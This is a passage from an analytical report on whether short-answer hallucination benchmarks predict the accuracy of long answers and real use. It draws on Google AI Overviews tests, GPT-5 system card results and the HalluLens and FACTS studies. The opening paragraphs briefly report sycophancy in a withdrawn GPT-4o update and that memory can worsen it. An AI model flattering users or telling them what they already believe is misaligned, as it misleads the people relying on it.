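After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good, and would give more weight to testers' impressions. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to publicly explain even subtle updates and their known limitations. The sycophancy results in the GPT-5 system card show OpenAI has started measuring this behaviour. Outsiders have less evidence about whether it would now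 delay a release because a tester felt uneasy.

In the same account, OpenAI says it has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so in general. One plausible reason is that memory can give the model information about a user's beliefs before the user mentions them in the current chat. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, both the original and the warm models made more errors when a question included a wrong belief.

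Updates also make it harder to know which model a score describes. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year without changing its name. Wei and colleagues published GPT-4o's SimpleQA score in 2024, so anyone who looked it up in April 2025 would have learned little about how the latest version behaved.

### Web search and Google's AI Overviews

Web search can help a model answer short factual questions more than any other addition. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools scored almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, and search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate on HalluHard. But tools also create new ways for a model to fail. Le Jeune and colleagues asked models to find Argentinian restaurants within 2.8 kilometres of Kumbo, a town in Cameroon, using a tool that needed coordinates. The coordinates in the paper's example answer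 are about 260 kilometres from the town, so any restaurants the tool found there could be real but useless to the person who asked.

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google began showing prominently above its search results in 2024. The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, to check their accuracy. The newspaper published the results in April 2026, in an article that the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

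Oumi's program searched Google for each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, repeating the search several times if no overview appeared. It then saved the overview and the passages it linked to. GPT-5 judged whether the overview contained the correct answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the sources supported each claim. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two.

| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
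|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers not fully supported by their links | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and fully supported, of all answers | 54% | 40% |

Oumi gives the last figure as 39%, which differs only by rounding. The product's accuracy improved by 6 points, but its result on the stricter measure got worse by about 14.

The two measures cover different parts of the overview. "Correct" refers only to the fact the question asked for. For example, one overview gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*. The share of overviews with no false statements was therefore probably lower than 91%.

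An overview is "fully supported" only if its links support every claim in it. If the link supports the answer but doesn't support one extra detail, the whole overview fails. So the 56% can include overviews whose main answer readers could check, although some press reports could give the impression that it doesn't.

Longer overviews could also explain the increase from 37% to 56%. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of being supported, an overview with four claims would have a 34% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and one with eight would have a 57% chance. Oumi doesn't compare the length of the overviews in the two rounds, so we can't tell whether Google's citations got worse or Gemini 3 wrote more.

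Oumi also reports that the sources supported only 67% of claims in the Gemini 3 overviews. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found only 11% of 98,020 claims unsupported by the cited pages, but it used trending queries rather than the obscure trivia Oumi used. The two studies may also have counted support differently. Oumi gave its grader only the linked passages, page titles and addresses, so a claim supported elsewhere on a page would have counted as unsupported. Oumi acknowledges that Google's model may have used that other text.

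Some overviews were wrong even though Google had found the right page. A user asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, and Google linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction. Another error came from the sources. Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1986, but Google gave the year as 1987, citing a Wikipedia page that contained both dates, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Facebook page that didn't give the opening date.

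### How much did search help?

The Miami Herald article says Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time in Google's own tests without search. This figure is probably the remainder from the 72.1% accuracy that Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified. If so, it includes questions the model declined to answer as well as false answers.

The error rate was 9% with search and 28% without it, but the comparison is rough because the two tests used different versions of SimpleQA and possibly different models. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Google Search was probably running a less capable Flash version of Gemini 3. If so, search may have helped more than the difference between the two rates indicates, because a weaker model with search scored higher than a stronger one without it.

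The Times article says that Gemini 3 answered the most complex questions, so other models may have answered some of the rest. Digital Today notes that measured accuracy can fluctuate if a service uses different models for different queries. The published score of Google's best model is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of Google's search page. Testing the search page itself is better, but the score only applies to the mix of models that answered those questions at that time.

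### The dispute over Oumi's test

Google said that the study had "serious holes" and complained, among other things, that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers. It does, but Wei and colleagues found real problems with only about 3% of the answers they rechecked. If the overviews were right but marked wrong in every such case, their accuracy in February would have been about 94% instead of 91%. Faulty reference answers also probably don't explain the improvement since October, because Oumi used the same questions in both rounds.

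Oumi replied that each Gemini model's scores on SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified, the corrected version that Google prefers, are within about three points of each other. This reply is weak because when Haas and colleagues built SimpleQA Verified, they deliberately favoured questions that models got wrong to make up for removing the faulty ones. Similar scores therefore don't show that the faults were harmless.

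*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Google also objected to using one AI system to grade another. The objection matters little for the 91% figure, because comparing a short fact with a reference answer is easy, and Wei and colleagues' grader rarely got it wrong. Judging whether a source supports a claim is much harder, as the graders of long texts showed.

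Oumi checked its graders by hand on a small sample. For 25 accurate overviews, it reports that HallOumi made no false positive judgements and about 3% false negatives. These are presumably shares of claims, since 3% of 25 overviews is less than one. Oumi doesn't say what counts as a "positive". If it means an unsupported claim, as is usual for a hallucination detector, the grader missed a few unsupported claims and the 56% is slightly too low. If it means a supported claim, the grader wrongly rejected 3% of those. An overview with ten supported claims would then have about a 26% chance of failing, and the true figure could be well below 56%.

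Google's strongest objection is that people don't search for the things in SimpleQA. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this was "somewhat valid". Sap defended testing through the ordinary search page because Google offers researchers no more controlled way to query the product. Oumi has no data on everyday searches with which to answer the objection. Using SimpleQA Verified would not have answered it either, because its questions are selected from SimpleQA.

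It's hard to say which way this biases the result. The Decoder notes that SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one model had failed, which should make the error rate unusually high. But those models didn't have search, and an obscure fact can be easy to find if one good page states it clearly. Everyday searches include many easier questions, along with health questions and news stories whose facts keep changing.

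Oumi's selection of overviews also adds some uncertainty. Oumi graded only those whose links all led to specific passages that its program could find, and it doesn't say how many of the 4,326 searches remained. But even with only 1,000 graded answers in each round, chance would be unlikely to explain a rise from 85% to 91%.

The test is therefore good evidence that AI Overviews became more accurate on obscure factual questions, and that they still got roughly one in ten wrong in February. It is weaker evidence that their citations got worse. It can't show whether ordinary search results would have informed people better because, as The Decoder points out, nobody tested those on the same questions.

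### From an error rate to a number of errors

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. The Times article applied Oumi's error rate to all of these searches and reported tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. An error rate of 9% gives 51 million. Sims reports more than 57 million in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, which matches an error rate of 10%.

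Other outlets got very different totals from the same test. TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* reports 600 million wrong answers a day in its headline, about half the total that the Times's method would give. Digital Today reports tens of millions a day, less than a tenth of the total from the Times's method.

Multiplying by all searches treats every search as if it produced an overview. The calculation should be

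*wrong overviews* = *N* × *s* × *e*,

where *N* is the number of searches, *s* is the share that show an overview, and *e* is the share of those overviews that are wrong. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found overviews on 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries, and on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. SimpleQA consists entirely of questions, and Oumi also repeated searches that didn't produce an overview at first, so its test says little about *s*.

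The table uses 571 million searches an hour. The error rates of 2% and 20% are invented, because nobody outside Google knows how often overviews are wrong on everyday searches.

| Searches with an overview | Overviews that are wrong | Wrong overviews an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 51 million |
| 13.7% | 9% | 7 million |
| 13.7% | 2% | 1.6 million |
| 13.7% | 20% | 16 million |

Correcting only the share of searches that show overviews reduces the total by a factor of seven. The 13.7% is itself a rough guide, since trending queries are not a random sample of all searches. The error rate is a bigger problem, because it has to be measured on the searches where people see overviews. A SimpleQA score can't estimate how often an overview would mislead someone who types the name of their bank to reach its website, because that person isn't asking a factual question.

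The real total could still be millions an hour, which would be a good reason to worry about the product's scale. Google could estimate the total by sampling its search logs and having independent experts check the overviews. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that Google has published no comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data.

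## How well do short-answer scores predict the other results?

The most direct way to check whether short-answer scores predict other results is to give the same models both kinds of test. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, reports results for SimpleQA, two tests of long answers, and prompts that OpenAI calls representative of real ChatGPT conversations.

### Seven models on four tests

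In LongFact, models write detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects, such as people and places. In FActScore, they write biographies. For both, o3 listed the claims in each answer, then looked them up online in batches of ten. The tested models could browse the web in the test on real traffic, but not in the other tests below.

| Model | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: wrong | LongFact concepts: claims wrong | LongFact objects: claims wrong | FActScore: claims wrong | Real traffic: claims wrong | Real traffic: answers with a major error |
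|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% | – | – |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% | – | – |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% | – | – |

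The LongFact and FActScore figures come from an OpenAI bar chart. The bars were matched to models by the order of the legend, and the result is consistent with OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3.

### Predicting the level

SimpleQA's error rates are much too high to predict error rates on the other tests. gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of SimpleQA's questions incorrectly, but only 4.5% of its claims on real traffic were wrong. The gap arises mainly because SimpleQA's designers kept questions that models got wrong, and because a model writing a long answer largely determines which facts it includes.

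The SimpleQA error rate was about nine times the rate of wrong claims on real traffic for gpt-5-thinking, but less than four times for o3. Dividing a model's SimpleQA error rate by a fixed number therefore doesn't reliably predict its error rate on real traffic.

The long-answer tests were also poor guides to the error rate in real use. In a separate run with browsing, OpenAI found that 0.7–1.0% of gpt-5-thinking's claims on LongFact and FActScore were wrong. On real traffic, also with browsing, the rate was at least four times as high. Users may ask for harder things than biographies of notable people, or the two graders may have applied different standards.

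### Predicting the ranking

A rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of models. Spearman's version is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With *n* models and no ties, it is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

On SimpleQA, the four models tested on real traffic rank, from best to worst, gpt-5-thinking, o3, gpt-5-main and GPT-4o, whether by right answers or by wrong ones. Ranking them by the share of wrong claims on real traffic gives the same order, except that o3 and gpt-5-main change places. The rank correlation *ρ* is therefore 0.8. This is weak evidence that SimpleQA predicts the order on real traffic, because four of the 24 possible orders give 0.8 or more, so a random order would do as well one time in six.

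Counting answers with a major error reduces *ρ* to 0.4, because o3 drops to last place. A buyer who relied on SimpleQA would correctly choose gpt-5-thinking. But between o3 and gpt-5-main, the buyer would choose o3, which made major errors in almost twice as many answers.

All seven models took the long tests without browsing. The next table gives the rank correlations between four SimpleQA measures and the share of wrong claims on the long tests. A positive number means that models that did better on SimpleQA also tended to do better on the long test. For abstentions, "better" means abstaining more often.

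| SimpleQA measure | LongFact concepts | LongFact objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | −0.33 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Wrong answers, of all questions | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Wrong answers, of questions attempted | −0.11 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Abstentions | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.47 |

With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and none of these correlations do. o3 answered 54% of SimpleQA's questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-nano only 11%, yet o3's error rate on FActScore was three times nano's. The smaller model may have kept to facts it knew, or it may have written less. We can't tell, because the charts of long answers don't show how many claims each model made.

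Longer answers alone don't make a benchmark a good substitute for real use. FActScore was no better than SimpleQA at ranking the four models on real traffic. Its rank correlation was 0.4 with the share of wrong claims and 0.8 with the share of answers that had a major error, while SimpleQA's were 0.8 and 0.4. The LongFact questions about objects did worse. GPT-4o had the lowest error rate on them but the highest rate of wrong claims on real traffic.

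### Predicting the size of an improvement

OpenAI lists o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o as the predecessors of gpt-5-thinking, gpt-5-thinking-mini and gpt-5-main, respectively. The next table shows how much the error rate changed from each old model to its successor, as a percentage of the old rate.

| Error rate | o3 to gpt-5-thinking | o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini | GPT-4o to gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|---|
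| SimpleQA, wrong answers | −13% | −65% | −10% |
| LongFact concepts | −81% | −61% | −11% |
| LongFact objects | −82% | −81% | +18% |
| FActScore | −85% | −90% | +23% |
| Real traffic, claims wrong | −65% | – | −26% |
| Real traffic, answers with a major error | −78% | – | −44% |

SimpleQA scores gave almost no indication of how much better gpt-5-thinking would be than o3. Accuracy rose by one point, which could easily be chance with 4,326 questions, and wrong answers fell by 13%. The share of answers with a major error fell by 78% on real traffic. OpenAI also reports an eightfold reduction in hallucinations on difficult health conversations.

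SimpleQA accuracy would have been a misleading predictor of the long-test results. It rose by two points from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, which had higher error rates on two of the three long tests, and fell by two points from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini, which did much better on the long tests. The share of wrong SimpleQA answers was more useful. It fell from the older model to the newer one in all three pairs, and by far the most in the pair that improved most on FActScore.

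Part of gpt-5-main's improvement on real traffic came from writing less. OpenAI reports an average of 5.9 correct claims per answer for gpt-5-main and 6.8 for GPT-4o. Including wrong claims, the totals are about 6.5 and 7.8, so the new model had about 16% fewer opportunities to make a mistake. This helps explain why answers with a major error fell by more than the error rate per claim. gpt-5-thinking gave almost as many correct claims per answer as o3 (7.2 compared with 7.7), so brevity explains little of its improvement.

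### What else could explain the differences?

All seven models come from one developer, and only four have results on real traffic. The tests also differ in several ways, any of which could make their results disagree. SimpleQA has short answers, no browsing and a reference answer for the grader, whereas the real traffic has answers of any length, browsing, and a grader that must find its own evidence.

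Browsing reduced o3's error rate on FActScore from 24.2% to 5.7% and o4-mini's from 37.7% to 5.1%, which put o4-mini ahead of o3. For the five models that OpenAI tested this way, the rank correlation between SimpleQA accuracy without browsing and FActScore errors with browsing is −0.05.

OpenAI says that in training the newer models it focused especially on reducing hallucinations in open-ended factual answers, and that it added LongFact and FActScore to its evaluations for this reason. This focus gave the models an advantage on long answers that had little to do with how many obscure facts they knew. A developer that focused on short questions might have produced the opposite pattern.

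o3 graded the LongFact and FActScore answers, including its own. Its answers got some of the lowest scores, so bias towards its own answers doesn't seem to explain the results.

### Later OpenAI models

Reports on later releases suggest that the size of an improvement depends on which conversations a developer tests. In *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, Peters reports that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than the previous default model on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

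It can matter even more whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. According to the newsletter karozieminski, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 shows that the model's individual claims were right about 23% more often than GPT-5.4's, but that the share of answers with any mistake fell by only 3%. The newsletter attributes this difference to GPT-5.5 putting more facts into each answer, which is arithmetically plausible. If the risk of error per claim fell from 10% to 7.7% while answers grew from 10 claims to 13, the chance of at least one error would stay at about 65%.

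Even the same model's error rate can change between system cards. The news site Aigazine reports that, according to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, 1.1% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong and 7.3% of its answers had a major error. In August 2025 the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. If Aigazine copied them correctly, the share of wrong claims fell by about three quarters while the share of answers with a major error rose by about half, presumably because OpenAI had changed the prompts, the grading or the model. A short-answer score is unlikely to predict an error rate that changes this much when the developer repeats its own test.

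Other developers' reports still feature short tests prominently. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored highest on 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult factual questions, where it answered 60.1% correctly, compared with 41% for Opus 4.6. It also led on SimpleQA Verified and on AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 economically relevant domains. These results suggest that short factual tests predict one another fairly well, but we can't infer from them how the model would do in long texts.

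### Comparisons across developers

HalluLens, from Bang and colleagues, tested 13 models on both short and long answers. The models are old, and range from small open ones with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o. The short test has 5,000 questions generated from Wikipedia pages of varying prominence, and the long test has 250 requests for at least a paragraph. Llama models graded the answers to both against Wikipedia.

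Absolute scores differed between the short and long tests here too. Ten of the 13 models had higher precision in long answers than accuracy on the short questions they attempted. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, was right on 15% of the short questions it attempted, while Wikipedia supported 45% of the model's claims in long answers. The long test excluded the most obscure half of the topics, which must explain some of the difference.

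The three exceptions were all Llama 3.1 models. They refused 52–83% of the short questions, so their accuracy was measured mainly on questions they were likely to get right. They refused only 9–23% of the long requests, and their precision was lower. A high score on attempted questions can result from skipping questions the model would probably get wrong, and a model may be less selective when it writes a paragraph.

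Models that made fewer errors on the short questions they attempted tended to have higher precision in long answers, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.62. The agreement was weaker among the top models. Llama 3.1 405B made the fewest errors on attempted short questions but ranked fourth for precision in long answers, behind GPT-4o and two Claude models.

Newer commercial models give a less encouraging picture. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, compared 15 of them on four tests:

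- **Parametric** has 2,104 short questions based on what users look up, which models must answer from memory. The designers kept only questions that five open models all got wrong.
- **Search** has 1,884 short questions, most of which require several steps, and gives every model the same search tool.
- **Grounding** gives the model a document and asks for a long answer based only on that document. An answer passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support and the answer addresses the request.
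- **Multimodal** asks questions about images. An answer must cover the essential facts without contradicting the image, the reference facts or common knowledge.

Parametric is the closest of these to SimpleQA. The table gives rank correlations, with approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the scores published in HalluLens and FACTS.

| Short-answer score | Other result | Models | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
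|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluLens, errors on attempted questions | Precision in long answers | 13 | 0.62 | 0.10 to 0.87 |
| HalluLens, right answers | F1@32 in long answers | 13 | 0.60 | 0.08 to 0.87 |
| FACTS Parametric | Multimodal | 15 | 0.54 | 0.04 to 0.82 |
| FACTS Parametric | Grounding | 15 | 0.28 | −0.27 to 0.69 |
| FACTS Parametric | Search | 15 | 0.23 | −0.32 to 0.67 |

The correlations are highest where the model has to rely on its own knowledge, as it does for HalluLens's long answers and many questions about images. They are low where a document or a search engine supplies the facts. o3 came fourth on Parametric but fourteenth on Grounding, while Gemini 2.5 Flash came ninth on Parametric and second on Grounding. This suggests that the source of the facts may affect the correlations at least as much as the length of the answer does.

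Some of the disagreement comes from how Cheng and colleagues built the tests. They removed Search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and for one group of questions they also removed those Gemini could answer with standard search tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last on Search and Gemini 2.5 Pro came thirteenth. Leaving out these two models raises the correlation between Parametric and Search from 0.23 to 0.47.

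Grading may also have affected the order of the models on Grounding. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which came second and third among the models they judged. Cheng and colleagues used judges from two companies because models tend to favour their own output, but each judge can still favour models from its own family. On 320 answers that people had also rated, the judges' ratings matched people's 76% and 72% of the time. Approving every answer would have matched about 80% of the time, because people had rated about four fifths of the answers as grounded.

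### How uncertain are these correlations?

The intervals in the table are wide because a study of 15 models has only 15 data points, however many questions each model answers. The usual method converts a correlation *r* to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)),

adds and subtracts 1.96 / √(*n* − 3), and converts both ends back. With ten models and a correlation of 0.6, *z* is 0.69 and the margin is 0.74, which gives an interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. Such a result is compatible with no relationship at all and with a very close one. About 56 models would be needed to raise the lower end to 0.4.

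Even these intervals are too narrow, because the method treats the models as independent. HalluLens's 13 models come from six families, and models in the same family share training data and methods. The method is also only approximate for rank correlations.

Short-answer and long-answer scores could also correlate across models even if each model got different facts right in the two formats. When ul Islam and colleagues asked for the same facts both ways, models often got a fact right in one format but not the other.

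### Is it just general capability?

If larger or better-trained models do better at nearly everything, their scores on short questions and long answers would rise together. The short test would then predict the long one, but a test of algebra would too, because all three scores would reflect general ability.

There is some evidence that general capability helps models give factual long answers. *MAD-Fact* (2025) found that larger and more recent models were generally more factual in long texts, but that strong reasoning or coding ability did not guarantee this.

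A partial correlation estimates what remains after removing a third factor. If *S* is the short score, *L* the long score and *G* general capability, it is

*r<sub>SL·G</sub>* = (*r<sub>SL</sub>* − *r<sub>SG</sub>r<sub>LG</sub>*) / √((1 − *r<sub>SG</sub>*²)(1 − *r<sub>LG</sub>*²)).

HalluLens allows a rough version of this calculation, with the number of parameters standing in for capability. Developers have published that number for ten of the 13 models. Among these ten, the rank correlation between errors on short questions and precision in long answers is 0.62, about the same as for all 13. Size has a rank correlation of 0.77 with the short score and 0.83 with the long one. The partial correlation is then

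(0.62 − 0.77 × 0.83) / √((1 − 0.77²)(1 − 0.83²)) ≈ −0.04.

Once we knew a model's size, its short score didn't help predict its long score. Using right answers and F1@32 instead gives −0.41, so models that did well on short questions for their size tended to do somewhat worse on long ones.

Both results are uncertain. With only ten models and one factor controlled for, the confidence interval around −0.04 runs from about −0.68 to 0.64. Size is also a crude measure of capability, since Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion parameters, had lower long precision than all four smaller models. A better analysis would use many more models and an independent capability score.

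Whether the partial correlation matters depends on the decision. Someone who knows only two models' short-answer scores can use the ordinary correlation, whatever causes it. But a buyer usually compares models of about the same size and age, or already knows their results on other benchmarks. The HalluLens data give little reason to think that the short-answer score adds much information for that buyer. Confounding by general capability could also help explain why the correlations in FACTS are lower. Its models are all fairly capable, so differences in capability contribute less to agreement between tests.

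### Caution carries over better than accuracy

The strongest relationship in these data is between how often models refuse short questions and how often they refuse long requests. In HalluLens, the rank correlation between the two is 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 0.99. Models ranked in nearly the same order on both tasks, even though refusal rates differed greatly between them. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 64% of the short questions and 9% of the long requests.

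Bang and colleagues also asked the models about things that don't exist, such as an invented species or a fictional Hong Kong bookshop. Models that refused more of the ordinary short questions were much less likely to treat these things as real, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The share of short questions a model got right had almost no correlation with this result (0.05). GPT-4o, which got the most short questions right, treated the invented things as real about 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for Llama 3.1 8B, which got the fewest right.

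FACTS shows a similar pattern between two short tests, one answered from memory and the other with a search tool. The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.79 for how often models declined to answer and 0.23 for accuracy. In the GPT-5 system card, o3 and o4-mini almost never declined to answer on SimpleQA and had the highest error rates on all three long tests.

These correlations probably reflect each developer's training as well as the individual models. Llama 3.1 and Claude models were among the most cautious in HalluLens, so the number of independent cases is closer to the number of developers than to 13. Caution also has a drawback, as Llama 3.1 8B refused 83% of the short questions even though Wikipedia had the answers to all of them.

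Still, a leaderboard that reports only accuracy leaves out what may be the most transferable part of a short-answer result.

### Do hallucination detectors transfer?

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, September 2025) tested whether methods developed on short answers also work on long ones. It used probes, which are simple classifiers that run on a model's internal activity as it writes, to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details.

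The researchers trained some probes only on short answers to trivia questions and others only on long answers to LongFact prompts. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen hallucinated detail than to a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Training data | Tested on short answers | Tested on long answers |
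|---|---|---|
| Short answers | Best | About 0.10 behind |
| Long answers | Less than 0.05 behind | Best |

Adding more short training examples improved the probes trained on short answers but didn't close the gap. Probes transferred in both directions, but better from long answers to short ones. One possible reason is that long answers contain many kinds of detail in many contexts, so training on them covers most of what a probe needs for trivia, whereas each trivia example contains only a single answer.

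More worryingly, a developer who chooses a detection method by its results on short answers may pick one that does much worse on long text. For Llama 3.1 8B, a method based on the model's uncertainty about its next word scored 0.94 on trivia, slightly better than the 0.92 of a simple probe trained on a mixture of short and long answers. On LongFact's long answers, the uncertainty method fell to 0.74 and the probe only to 0.85.

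Part of the general decline on long text may come from errors in the labels. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the long answers using web search. When Obeso and colleagues inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, this procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Such mistakes limit the score any detector can reach, but they don't obviously explain why one method lost so much more than the other.

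The result concerns detectors, not the models' own truthfulness. It suggests that some of the internal signs of a false answer are the same in short answers and long text, but that others that matter in long text rarely appear in short answers.

### Does training on short answers help with long ones?

Direct evidence on this is scarce. A clean experiment would reward only one of two copies of a model for correct short answers, then compare their long texts. The nearest evidence is the reverse case in the GPT-5 system card, where OpenAI focused on open-ended answers. On the long tests, gpt-5-thinking made over 80% fewer errors than o3, but its SimpleQA accuracy was almost the same. Many other things changed between the two models, but the results show that a developer can greatly improve long answers without teaching a model many more obscure facts.

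The effect of short-answer training on long texts probably depends on what the model learns. It could earn more reward by more reliably recalling facts it already knows, which should help in any format. It could also learn to guess whenever it is unsure, which raises accuracy on short questions but could fill a long text with invented details. Subtracting points for wrong answers would discourage guessing, and the evidence on refusals suggests that the resulting caution might carry over to long texts.

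Bang and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that further training on new facts can encourage models to hallucinate. A developer who trains a model on the kinds of facts a short-answer benchmark covers could therefore raise its score but make it less reliable elsewhere.

### The case for short tests

Short tests are hard to replace partly because they are cheaper and quicker to grade. At the speed and price given earlier for SAFE, checking one model's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts would cost about $1,100 and take more than 1,000 hours of processing, although a developer could run many checks in parallel. A grader for SimpleQA only has to compare a short reply with a reference answer.

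Short tests are also easy to repeat. Bang and colleagues generated a new set of 5,000 questions for each of three runs. The standard deviation of the scores across runs averaged about one percentage point, and the models' ranking stayed the same. Using new questions makes it less likely that a model has memorised the answers. Having many questions helps to detect small changes. With SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of less than one percentage point.

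Short answers can also be graded more reliably. The grader for the short questions in HalluLens judged correctness accurately 96% of the time and refusals 97% of the time, much more often than the judges for long answers in FACTS. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) found that most automatic measures of faithfulness had higher correlations on short answers than on long ones. Exact matching, the simplest method, couldn't be used on long answers because none of them matched the reference word for word.

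Some short tests are scored less reliably. Bang and colleagues found that more than 200 of the Llama 3.1 405B answers marked wrong by TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scoring, about a quarter of the benchmark, could have been factually correct. According to one reference answer, "WIKI" does not stand for anything, so the model was marked wrong for explaining that the word comes from the Hawaiian "wikiwiki".

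A low score on a well-made short-answer test predicts other results more reliably than a high score does. On SimpleQA, o4-mini gave far more wrong answers than any other model in the system card, and it also had the highest error rate on FActScore. In HalluLens, the two models that made the most errors on the short questions they attempted, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, came eleventh and twelfth of 13 for precision in long answers. But Llama 3.1 8B, which had the fourth-lowest error rate on the short questions it attempted, came tenth when it had to write a paragraph.
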